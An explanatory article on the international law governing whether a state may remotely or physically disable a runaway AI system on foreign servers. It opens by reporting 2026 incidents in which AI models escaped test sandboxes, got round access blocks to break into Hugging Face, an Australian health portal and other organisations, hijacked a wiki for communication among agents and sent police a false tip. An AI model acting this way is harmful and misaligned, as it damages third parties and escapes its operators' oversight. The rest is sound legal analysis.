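# May a state disable a dangerous AI system on servers in another country? The international law

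## How could an AI system on foreign servers become a legal problem between states?

International law has not settled whether a state may disable a dangerous AI system on servers in another country. A *dangerous AI system* here means one that is causing, or is about to cause, serious harm across a border, whether because people misuse it or because it acts outside its operators' control. The *host state* is the country where the servers are located, and the *acting state* is the country that disables them or considers doing so. A *disabling operation* is any act, remote or physical, that stops the servers or the whole data centre from working. No treaty deals specifically with such operations, and no court has ruled on one. Lawyers therefore have to apply general rules about territory, responsibility and force, most of which states settled before cloud computing existed.

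Until 2026 the question was largely hypothetical. That year, AI models built by two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into computers belonging to other companies and to public bodies abroad, although nobody at either company had intended it.

### What happened in 2026

The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them a research prototype it did not plan to release, could attack computer networks. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident,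 they copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. In its running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI ranks the incident as the most severe of its kind that it has identified.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day it linked this activity to the attack, informed Hugging Face and took its first containment measures, and on 21 July it told the public. The company that ran the models therefore contained them itself, a week after the damage. No government had to make a decision about another government because, as Sherman (2026) observed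 in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, an American model had broken into an American company.

An earlier intrusion did cross a border. On 18 June an OpenAI research team had an internal model look up Australian public spending on medicines. The model got round repeated blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Anthony Albanese disclosed this on 24 September, Australian time, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). The harm appears to have been slight. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, only aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).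 Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI's agents had also breached the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and the Victorian Department of Health.

The delay angered the Australian government most. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion, on 11 August, and another 30 to notify anyone in Australia (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, which passed the notice to the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The responsible minister heard at the end of that week and the prime minister at the weekend, so the public learned of the intrusion fourteen weeks after it happened. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give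 a full account first. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (OpenAI, 2026), and its chief strategy officer appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). By then OpenAI had cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned. But by the time anyone at the company knew of the intrusion, the question of who should stop the agent no longer arose.

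Late discovery was common in the other cases too. OpenAI agents left more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, a German programming wiki, in May and June, but researchers noticed only in late August (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). The agents had turned the site into a bulletin board for one another (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). After OpenAI's July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. Two of the three told the company they had detected nothing (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The damage in the Anthropic cases was more tangible than in the Medicare case. One model reached a production database, another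 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

The source of some incidents was never confirmed. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, found crude and apparently failed attempts by AI agents to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September but declined to attribute the attempts to OpenAI with confidence, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents at the time. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, lists this case next to one in which a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which was marked as spam. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands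 of incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Because incidents vary so much, that total does not show how many did any harm. Some were certainly serious. In October OpenAI disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data, and rated two of them "critical", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Those two had gone undisclosed for months.

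No government or company has reported that a state disabled servers in another country in response to these events. Albanese spoke to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, announced a taskforce, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether to bring in the federal police. OpenAI briefed Canadian officials. Anything more drastic would have made little sense, since the developer had a known address, ran the models itself and wanted the behaviour to end.

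The incidents nonetheless raised two issues that matter between states. First, a hostile act may now occur without anyone having decided on it. Cory Alpert pointed out in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* (2026) that technology from an ally's company had breached a government network without any suggestion that Washington or OpenAI had ordered it. If the agent had belonged to a Russian or Chinese entity, Alpert wrote, Australia would have taken the hack for a deliberate political choice. Australia also had weeks to investigate, whereas leaders in an acute crisis might have minutes. Second, AI companies hold almost all the evidence a victim needs to understand an intrusion, as Stone noted. Stone added that Altman had spoken of petabytes of logs still to work through. A government considering action against foreign servers might have to rely on a foreign company's account of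 what those servers were doing, or act without one.

The incidents so far have been matters between companies, or between companies and governments, according to Tsvetelina van Benthem's *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. She expected that they might soon affect relations between states.

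### A worked case

Suppose that an AI system which nobody controls is running on rented machines in a commercial data centre in the host state. From there it is breaking into hospital and power-grid networks in the acting state. The same halls serve 40,000 other customers, among them the host state's own tax office. The acting state is weighing four acts:

1. It asks the host state and the company that runs the data centre to stop the system (the request).
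2. It remotely stops the AI system's rented machines and nothing else (the targeted stop).
3. It remotely cuts power and cooling to the halls, which ruins some of the hardware (the power cut).
4. It attacks the data centre physically (the strike).

The case differs from those of 2026 mainly in that there is no operator to contact. It does not matter whether the system began with a criminal, a careless company or a test that went wrong, as long as no person directs it now and no government ever did. The case leaves the host state's position open because much of the law depends on it. The host may agree to help, refuse, want to help but lack the means, or, in the first hours, not have answered yet.

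Australia in effect made such a request, except that it could go straight to the developer. The targeted stop, if it works as planned, does not affect the building or the other customers. The power cut shows that a remote operation can still do serious harm, since it destroys property and takes 40,000 bystanders offline. The host state may not regard the halls as ordinary commercial premises. Van Benthem notes that the United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and a government that has done this may react to interference with a data centre much as it would to interference with a power station. The tax office also gives the halls a public function alongside their private ones.

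### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature. States make it mainly through treaties, which bind the states that join them, and custom, which binds states generally. Custom arises when states follow a practice widely and consistently in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The most important treaty for the worked case is the 1945 Charter of the United Nations. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. Most of the other rules relevant to the case are customary, including those on when a state is responsible for a wrong and what may excuse it.

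Custom has no official text, so lawyers rely heavily on written attempts to state it. The most authoritative is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of 34 legal experts, completed in 2001 after more than four decades of work. The General Assembly took note of the articles and commended them to governments but did not make them a treaty, so they are not binding in themselves. They carry weight because courts and governments treat much of what they contain as custom. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, did so with the draft rule on necessity in 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube. It did the same in 2007 with the rule on attributing the acts of private groups to states, in the genocide case Bosnia and Herzegovina brought against Serbia. Other articles are less settled,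 and states still disagree, for instance, about whether a country that has not itself suffered a wrong may join in countermeasures against the wrongdoer.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* of 2017 has less authority but addresses the subject more directly. A group of independent experts wrote it at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a research and training centre in Estonia. Its 154 rules restate how existing law applies to cyber operations in peace and war. The commentary on each rule, which is often more useful than the rule itself, records where the experts disagreed. Governments consult and cite the manual, but it is neither a treaty nor NATO policy, and its rules are only as reliable as the evidence that they reflect customary law. In 2021 the centre launched a project for a third edition, which it planned to take five years. Van Benthem still used 2.0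 when she analysed the AI incidents in October 2026.

Finally, more than thirty states have published national positions, which are official statements of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. The African Union and the European Union each adopted a common statement in 2024. A national position does not bind other states, but it is direct evidence of what a state believes the law to be, and customary law depends partly on such beliefs. It is also awkward for a government to break a strict rule it has endorsed in writing, or to complain when others follow a looser rule it has endorsed. Many positions discuss sovereignty and the use of force at length, but governments drafted most of them with hostile states and criminal gangs in mind, and an AI system that no one directs fits neither description well.

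These materials support some conclusions much more strongly than others. It is settled that a state may not bomb a building in another country without a legal justification. Governments have taken opposite positions in writing on whether a remote operation that breaks nothing violates the other country's sovereignty. Any conclusion about how these rules apply to an AI system outside human control, including in the worked case, has not been tested by a court or confirmed by a body of state practice.

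### Breach, attribution and excuse

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. If an operation meets both conditions, the remaining question is whether the state has an excuse.

*Attribution* is the legal test for treating conduct as the conduct of a state. It will seldom be legally difficult for a disabling operation, though investigators may struggle to establish who carried the operation out. Under Article 4, the acts of a state's organs, such as its army or intelligence service, are acts of the state. If the acting state hired a private security firm to carry out the targeted stop, the firm's conduct would also be attributed to the state under Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

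The dangerous AI system's actions are much harder to attribute to a state. States are not legally responsible for everything that happens on their territory or everything their companies do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make the rebels' abuses American conduct. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, and on the facts now public, the Medicare intrusion was not an act of the United States. In the worked case, the break-ins at the hospitals are not an act of the host state either, because its only link to them is that the data centre is on its territory.

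The result might change if a government ran the system itself. Van Benthem raises the case of a state that uses an AI model for its own cyber defence, and the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Article 7 makes a state responsible for the conduct of its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Its drafters were thinking of soldiers and officials. Extending it to software seems natural, because a state that chooses to act through a machine has little ground to disown what the machine does. But this is an argument by analogy, and it would not settle whether breaching the particular obligation requires intent.

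A *breach* is an act or omission that falls short of what an obligation requires. Depending on what it does, the acting state may violate the host state's sovereignty or the prohibition of force. The host state may commit a breach by standing by, because it owes its neighbours due diligence, which means taking feasible steps against serious harm from activity it knows about on its territory. Domestic law does not change whether either state is in breach. If a judge in the acting state issues a warrant for the targeted stop, the officials who carry it out will be safe from prosecution at home, but under Article 3 the warrant is no defence to a complaint from the host state.

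An act that breaches no obligation needs no justification. The request is such an act, and so are many measures that a host state would find unwelcome, such as expelling its diplomats or withdrawing aid that no treaty promises. International lawyers call these unfriendly but lawful measures retorsion. The acting state's lawyers should therefore establish whether the proposed act breaches an obligation before looking for a justification.

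These excuses are called *circumstances precluding wrongfulness*, and the Articles list six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Force majeure and distress don't apply to the worked case. Force majeure covers a state that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event has made materially unable to perform its obligation, for example when a storm drives a military aircraft into foreign airspace. It doesn't cover a state that shuts down a data centre on purpose. Distress covers a person, typically the captain of a ship or aircraft, who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care. The Commission rejected a wider reading that would have covered emergencies in general, so a government that acts for the population at large has to plead necessity instead, even though lives may be at stake in the hospitals.

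Under Article 26, none of the six excuses can justify breaching a peremptory norm, one of the few rules, such as the bans on genocide and aggression, from which states may never depart. Article 50 separately bars countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force. Under Article 27, an excuse lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it, and it leaves open whether the acting state must compensate others for their material losses. If the AI system has stopped, the acting state has to let the data halls come back on. It might also have to pay for the ruined hardware, even if a tribunal agreed that it had been right to cut the power.

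Outside this scheme, the UN Security Council could authorise an operation to disable the system, even by force, if it found a threat to international peace and no permanent member vetoed the operation.

That leaves four grounds the acting state might rely on without the Council. The limits of each are disputed, and the conditions below are the main things the state would have to show.

| Ground | What it requires | Could it cover the strike? |
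|---|---|---|
| Consent of the host state | Valid and freely given agreement, before or during the operation, from someone with authority to bind the host state; the acting state must stay within its terms | Yes, if the agreement extends that far |
| Countermeasures | An earlier breach by the host state itself; the aim of bringing it back to compliance; effects in proportion to the injury; as a rule, a prior demand and notice | No |
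| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest; no other way to avert it; no serious harm to an essential interest of the host state; no contribution by the acting state to the danger | Probably not; contested |
| Self-defence | An armed attack that has begun or, on a disputed view, is imminent; a response that is necessary and proportionate; a report to the Security Council. States disagree on whether an attack with no state behind it can qualify | Yes, if it meets every condition |

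## Does remotely switching off a foreign server violate the host state's sovereignty?

Of the four acts in the worked case, the request needs no legal excuse and the strike clearly needs one. The two remote acts, the targeted stop and the power cut, are harder to judge because no soldier, agent or aircraft crosses the border.

*Sovereignty* is a state's supreme authority over its own territory, including the computers there. States disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule. Some say it is, and that another state can break it simply by acting on the territory without permission. Others say it is a principle that explains other rules, such as the bans on force and on coercive intervention, but forbids nothing by itself. If the second group is right, a remote shutdown that involves neither force nor coercion is lawful, and the acting state needs no excuse for it.

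### The British position

The United Kingdom has argued most openly that sovereignty is only a principle. In *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, a speech he gave as attorney general, Wright (2018) considered the claim that interfering with another state's computer networks without its consent violates its territorial sovereignty. He was not persuaded that the general principle implied such a specific prohibition, and said the government's position was that "there is no such rule as a matter of current international law".

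The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) argues that a prohibition must be clearly established in custom or in a treaty, and that the general concept of sovereignty does not provide "a sufficient or clear basis for extrapolating a specific rule". Braverman repeated this as attorney general in her speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). She also wanted to leave room for the "perfectly legitimate everyday cyber activity" that crosses borders millions of times a second. Britain appears not to have changed its position since. Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (July 2026) cites nothing later than Braverman's speech for the British view.

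The United States took a less definite position in 2021, saying that a remote operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances" without accepting sovereignty as an independent rule. Kurosaki attributes both positions to the countries' interests, since their intelligence agencies routinely enter foreign networks without damaging them, and a rule of sovereignty would call the legality of that work into question.

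The British view still has a respectable legal basis. A customary rule requires states to follow it in practice as well as believe that it binds them, and state practice fits poorly with a rule that entry alone is unlawful. In 2015 intruders took the background-investigation records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials suspected China, yet a former head of the CIA and the NSA called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki replies that breaches do not abolish a rule. He reads the International Court of Justice's Nicaragua judgment to mean that a customary rule weakens when states claim a right to do what it forbids, whereas China denied the intrusion. But the denial is weak evidence that China thought the intrusion unlawful, since a government caught spying has many non-legal reasons to deny it.

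Wright looked for a rule specific to cyberspace, but his opponents rely on a much older rule about territory. In October 1946, mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel crippled two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Three weeks later, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the explosions, but it also held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, although Britain said it was only securing evidence. This precedent weakens the acting state's position in the worked case because in both cases the danger was real, the territorial state had done nothing about it, and the operation targeted only the danger.

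Britain can answer that its ships were physically in Albanian waters, whereas sending a signal to a foreign server involves no such presence. But its 2021 statement begins from the premise that international law applies in cyberspace on the same basis as elsewhere, which makes it harder for Britain to explain why territory should count for less there. Much depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who want a rule for computers or those who want an exception for them, and no court has decided this.

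### Any unauthorised access

France has the strictest position among the large Western powers. It considers "any unauthorised penetration by a State" of another state's systems a breach of sovereignty, according to *Scenario 23*, a hypothetical case with legal analysis from CCDCOE, the Estonian centre behind the Tallinn Manual. Iran has argued something similar.

The African Union adopted the same view in January 2024 on behalf of its 55 members. CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* declares unlawful "any unauthorized access by a State into the ICT infrastructure" (information and communications technology) on another state's territory. It expressly rejects any minimum level of harm below which access would be acceptable.

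The African Union's position is that a state may not exercise enforcement authority on foreign territory in response to unlawful cyber activity coming from there, even if its response harms nothing. This closely fits the worked case. Part of the African Union's reasoning is that states differ enormously in technical ability, so a right to reach into foreign networks would in practice "be reserved for the most powerful States", a phrase it borrows from the Corfu Channel judgment. The acting state would therefore need a legal excuse, but the text does not settle whether it would have one, because the African Union reserved its position on countermeasures and on the limits of the plea of necessity.

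In *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024), Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias welcomed this "pure" sovereignty and contrasted it with a "relative" kind, under which a violation depends on harm. In *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), Terry considers it very difficult, after a statement by 55 states, to maintain that spying on foreign servers is lawful if it does no harm. That is a large number of states, but Kurosaki rightly cautions that custom does not form by majority vote. The states whose interests the rule specially affects must also accept it, and these include those that carry out most of the intrusions.

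### States that look at the effects

Many Western governments take a position between Britain's and France's. They accept the rule but find a breach only when an operation has a certain effect. In its 2021 position, included in CCDCOE's collection of national positions, Norway described sovereignty as "not just a principle, but also a primary rule of international law". In Norway's view, whether an operation violates sovereignty depends on the nature of the operation, the scale of the intrusion and the consequences. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the tests in the Tallinn Manual, and CCDCOE lists the Czech Republic, Sweden and Switzerland among the states that follow them to some extent.

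Those tests come from Rule 4 of the manual, which prohibits states from conducting cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. An operation can violate sovereignty in either of two ways.

Remotely switching off a foreign server may infringe the host state's *territorial integrity*. In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, most experts agreed that causing physical damage from a distance is a violation. They also agreed that making equipment stop functioning can be one, but not on how serious the loss must be. Some would count a loss that forces the owner to repair or replace physical parts, and others would also count one that requires reinstalling the operating system. They reached no agreement about anything milder, such as deleting data, planting malware or merely gaining access.

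An operation may also violate sovereignty, regardless of its physical effects, if it interferes with or usurps *inherently governmental functions*. The manual's examples of interference include disrupting elections and tax collection. Usurpation means doing what only the territorial state may do, above all police work. The manual gives the example of a state that takes over a criminal network's control servers in another country, without that country's consent, to gather evidence for a prosecution. CCDCOE reports some uncertainty about whether this second test is part of the law, although several states have endorsed it.

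*Scenario 23* applies the tests to two operations against a hospital during a pandemic. A state's intelligence service steals eight months of vaccine research from a neighbour's largest public hospital, and floods the hospital's website with traffic for two days so that people cannot book virus tests or see their results. On CCDCOE's analysis, the theft probably does not violate sovereignty, because the hospital keeps its data and can continue its research. The flooding does, because it helps the virus spread and hampers the government's management of the crisis. But the finding about the virus depends on proof that the attack caused infections, which would be hard to establish if patients could have gone elsewhere for a test. A host state that complains of a disabling operation may have the same difficulty proving the effects of the outage.

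### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The United Nations talks narrowed the dispute but did not end it. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a chapter in a book from the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the dispute through a working group open to all UN members that met from 2021 to 2025. Austria, Brazil, France, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and several others maintained that sovereignty is a stand-alone rule and that violating it is an internationally wrongful act. Their view did not win consensus, and Israel and others warned against using the group's reports to settle the question.

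In the 2025 final report, states agreed that sovereignty applies to their conduct in cyberspace and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory. They also agreed that operations below the level of force may be contrary to "other principles of international law", such as sovereignty. France can read this wording as confirming that sovereignty is a rule, while Britain can point to the word "principles" to argue that it is not.

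Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published new positions shortly before the working group's last session (CADE, *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, 2025). Thailand had already supported the stand-alone rule in the talks. By early 2026, 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued a national position and ten more relied on the European Union's common text, according to the trade site ComplexDiscovery. The Global Mechanism, a permanent body, succeeded the working group and held its first plenary session in July 2026. The Australian delegate said there that all states agree that existing law applies (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Australian Statement on International Law*, 2026). According to a United Nations transcript, a cross-regional group of states described the remaining task as working out "how exactly it applies", which is roughly where the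 talks stood before.

### Coercive intervention

Even on the British view, a state may not intervene coercively in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice said in the Nicaragua case that a prohibited intervention must be coercive and must bear on a matter that the target state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Chatham House (2019) explains coercion as depriving a state of its free will to compel an outcome, or particular conduct, in such a matter.

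The purpose of an operation therefore counts as much as the damage. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* quotes Canada's example of a cyber operation that disrupts a major gas pipeline and so compels a government to change its position in negotiations over an energy agreement. If the pipeline had failed as a side effect of an operation against another target, the owners would have lost just as much gas, but it would be hard to say that anyone had compelled the government to do anything. A disabling operation is normally closer to this second case, because the acting state wants to stop the machines, not to use the outage to extract a concession.

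Britain does not treat sovereignty as a separate rule for cyber operations, and it reads coercion broadly. Braverman argues that an operation is coercive if it deprives a state of control over matters it may freely decide, even if it does not force the state into a specific act. Her list of likely violations includes cutting power to civil administration and disrupting the networks through which a state raises revenue, "for instance through taxation". The African Union also rejects the view that coercion must leave a state without any choice, but it defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will. An accidental outage would not easily fit that definition.

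### Data centres as assets worth protecting

AI is giving governments a reason to reconsider how much foreign intrusion they will tolerate. Kurosaki, a law professor at Tohoku University who has advised the Japanese government, argues that the stricter the rule on sovereignty, the better it protects a state's networks and the more it restricts what the state's own agencies may do abroad. States with strong agencies have preferred looser rules, but they now describe AI infrastructure as vital to their security. The British government calls the computing capacity behind AI "critical strategic assets", and the United States briefly placed export controls on advanced model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

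Kurosaki is concerned about theft and poisoning. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original running perfectly. An attacker who corrupts training data may plant a flaw that appears only years later, if at all. Neither act fits a test based on damage or loss of function, and neither compels a government to do anything. Only a rule against unauthorised access would clearly forbid both at the moment of entry. He concludes that customary law seems to be moving towards such a rule, and that AI may speed up the change.

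Kurosaki's argument is weaker for shutdowns than for theft. A shutdown has an immediate effect that its victim can see, so the effects-based view already offers some protection against it. A shared interest also does not create law, and Kurosaki concedes that domestic legislation is not evidence of what states believe international law to be. Japan, his own country, also has a reason to oppose a strict rule. It has authorised its agencies to enter and neutralise hostile systems remotely, and a strict rule would leave less room for that. A government that comes to fear runaway AI systems on foreign servers may want the same latitude, even if it wants its own data centres left alone.

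Van Benthem's analysis on EJIL: Talk! addresses two questions, one of which is the legal effect of designating data centres as critical infrastructure. She assumes without deciding that states have an obligation to respect sovereignty, and examines what it requires. The direct effect of the designation is domestic, obliging operators to reduce risks and report incidents. Van Benthem suggests that it may also affect how obligations derived from sovereignty apply.

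The United Kingdom, which designated data centres as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, is the obvious test case. It hosts more data centres than any other country in Western Europe, according to Slaughter and May's *Designating UK data centres as critical national infrastructure*. Macfarlanes' *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation* quotes the definition of the category, which covers infrastructure whose loss could severely affect essential services, national security or "the functioning of the state". A bill still on the government's agenda in May 2026 would go further by requiring operators to report incidents within 24 hours, according to BCLP's *If you build it, will they come*.

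Britain's designation of data centres as critical infrastructure should not by itself make a lawful operation unlawful, because a state cannot expand other states' obligations by reclassifying its own facilities. The designation can still serve as evidence, since it gives other governments notice that an outage is likely to have serious consequences and makes it hard for Britain to dismiss a similar outage abroad as trivial. The second Tallinn test, however, depends on whether the servers perform a function that belongs only to the state. A data centre holding hospital records and bank accounts may be critical to the country without performing any such function.

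Van Benthem also asks whether a state can violate sovereignty without meaning to, as in her example of the defensive AI model. The Articles on State Responsibility contain no general requirement of intent, so whether intent matters depends on the obligation in question. A state that disables an AI system means to stop the machines it targets, but intent becomes important when the operation spreads, for example if a command meant for the AI system's rented machines also takes down a neighbouring customer. The mistake should make no difference if sovereignty protects territory against certain effects, but it probably should if the complaint is coercion. Motive is separate from intent, and Britain's wish to clear the mines from Albanian waters did not make its minesweeping lawful.

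### The targeted stop and the power cut

The competing views give the following results in the worked case, assuming the host state has not consented and before any excuse is considered. No court has tested these results.

| View of the law | Targeted stop | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a violation (France, African Union) | Violation | Violation |
| A violation requires a certain effect (Tallinn Manual, Norway, Germany) | Disputed | Violation |
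| Only coercive intervention is unlawful below the level of force (United Kingdom) | Probably lawful | Arguable |

Under the effects-based view, whether a targeted stop violates sovereignty depends largely on how the acting state carries it out. If it ends the AI system's processes and the data centre can put the machines back to work at once, the loss of function is slight, and several of the Tallinn experts would have found no violation. If it wipes the disks and the company that owns the machines has to reinstall everything, some of them would have found one. That company is in the host state and its business is renting the machines out, which weakens the objection the acting state might raise that they lost only a function nobody wanted.

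The acting state also faces a risk under the governmental-functions test. Stopping a break-in in progress on another state's territory looks much like police work, whichever agency does it, and a state may not do police work abroad without permission. An intelligence service that presents the action as defending its own state's hospitals has a better argument than a prosecutor with a warrant, even if both send the same commands.

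On the British view, the targeted stop is probably lawful because it does not compel the host state to do anything. It might be unlawful if the host has considered the request and refused. The host is entitled to decide how to deal with a dangerous program on its own territory, within the limits of its duties to other states, and the operation would override that decision. Braverman's broad reading of coercion could cover this.

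Under the effects-based view, the power cut violates sovereignty because it ruins hardware, even if it doesn't amount to a use of force. It also takes the tax office offline. Braverman listed disrupting tax systems as a possible intervention, but added that an operation's overall scale and effect matter. An hour offline on a Sunday would therefore count for less than a week offline when returns are due. Some of the 40,000 customers may also serve people in other countries, and the African Union holds that an operation which impairs systems in a third state may also breach that state's sovereignty.

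The disagreement matters in practice for the targeted stop in particular. If Britain carried one out on servers in an African Union state, it could maintain that it had broken no rule and owed no justification, while the host could claim that it had been wronged and demand reparation. Each would be relying on a position it had published years earlier. If the host retaliated with a measure that was lawful only as a response to a wrong, Britain would have to regard the retaliation as the first breach.

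## When does disabling a data centre count as a use of force or an armed attack?

A state that violates another's sovereignty can still look for a legal excuse, but most excuses no longer apply once its operation counts as force. Countermeasures may not involve force, and necessity is a doubtful excuse because many lawyers regard at least the core of the ban on force as a peremptory norm. The remaining justifications are consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence, as Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen note in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

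The classification matters as much to the host state as to the acting state. If a disabling operation is an armed attack, the host may respond with force and ask its allies to join in. If the operation is a use of force but not an armed attack, the host is limited to unfriendly but lawful measures, countermeasures or a plea of necessity, according to *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of what governments have said about force in cyberspace.

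### Two thresholds

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other manner inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that this ban applies whatever weapon is used, and states now agree that the ban covers cyber operations.

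The ban on the use of force binds only states, so the AI system's break-ins at the hospitals cannot breach it unless a state is responsible for them. The 2013 first edition of the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* reports that most of its experts thought a host state does not use force merely by failing to stop such break-ins. There is a separate dispute over whether break-ins by an attacker with no state behind it could still be an armed attack.

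The distinction between force and armed attack comes from the 1986 Nicaragua judgment. The International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken the ban on force, including by attacking Nicaraguan ports, patrol boats and a naval base. It also treated arming and training the contras as force, but not merely funding them. The Court said that only the "most grave forms" of force are armed attacks, and it used an operation's scale and effects to distinguish an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident". A state can therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to use force in return.

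The United States rejects this gap. Its Defense Department's law of war manual states that self-defence "potentially applies against any illegal use of force", according to Lawfare's *Cyber Operations and the New Defense Department Law of War Manual*. Supporters of this view usually argue that a gap rewards attackers who keep each use of force just below the threshold for an armed attack. Opponents argue that removing the gap would let minor clashes become wars more easily, to which American officials answer that any response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that had publicly adopted the American position for cyber operations, and call it an outlier. The position would not clearly help the acting state, because a lower threshold makes it easier to claim self-defence against the AI system but also gives the host state a right of self-defence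 as soon as the disabling operation counts as force.

### Scale and effects

Under Rule 69 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a cyber operation counts as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Rule 71 also uses scale and effects to determine whether an operation is an armed attack. Germany, Norway, Canada and the African Union are among those that have endorsed this approach. The African Union says that scale includes an operation's duration, targets and weapons, while effects are the damage done. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, made the comparison in 2012 by asking whether an operation did the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would. His examples, which the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* repeats, were triggering a nuclear meltdown, opening a dam above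 a populated area and making aircraft crash.

The comparison is less helpful when nothing explodes or crashes, so for those cases the Tallinn experts listed factors that governments were likely to weigh. *Severity* is the most important, and the only one that can settle the matter alone. More than trivial physical harm to people or property is enough, and inconvenience never is. *Immediacy* is how quickly the consequences appear, which matters because slow ones leave time for diplomacy. *Directness* is how short the causal chain is, and *invasiveness* is how far an operation intrudes into systems that the target state wants to protect. The experts also listed whether anyone can measure the effects, whether the operation has a *military character*, how closely a state is involved, and whether the act resembles something the law generally permits, such as propaganda or economic pressure.

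The power cut looks much like force under these factors. Its effects are quick and direct, and engineers can count the ruined machines afterwards. Its military character would depend partly on whether an army's cyber command or a civilian agency ran it. But the experts offered the factors as a prediction of how governments would react, not as legal criteria. Denmark has endorsed most of them while noting that few other states have. Governments tend to choose the factors they prefer and add their own, as NATO did with the reversibility of the effects. The experts proposed the list only for the use of force, although Norway and the United States also apply it to armed attacks.

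The closest precedent for the power cut is Stuxnet, the malicious program that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force but could not agree whether it was an armed attack, as their lead author, Michael Schmitt, told The Washington Times (2013). Since they disagreed even about damage to a nuclear facility, a state could hardly be confident that wrecking commercial servers is an armed attack. According to Corn and Jensen, no state has asserted that Stuxnet was a use of force, which weakens it as evidence of what states believe.

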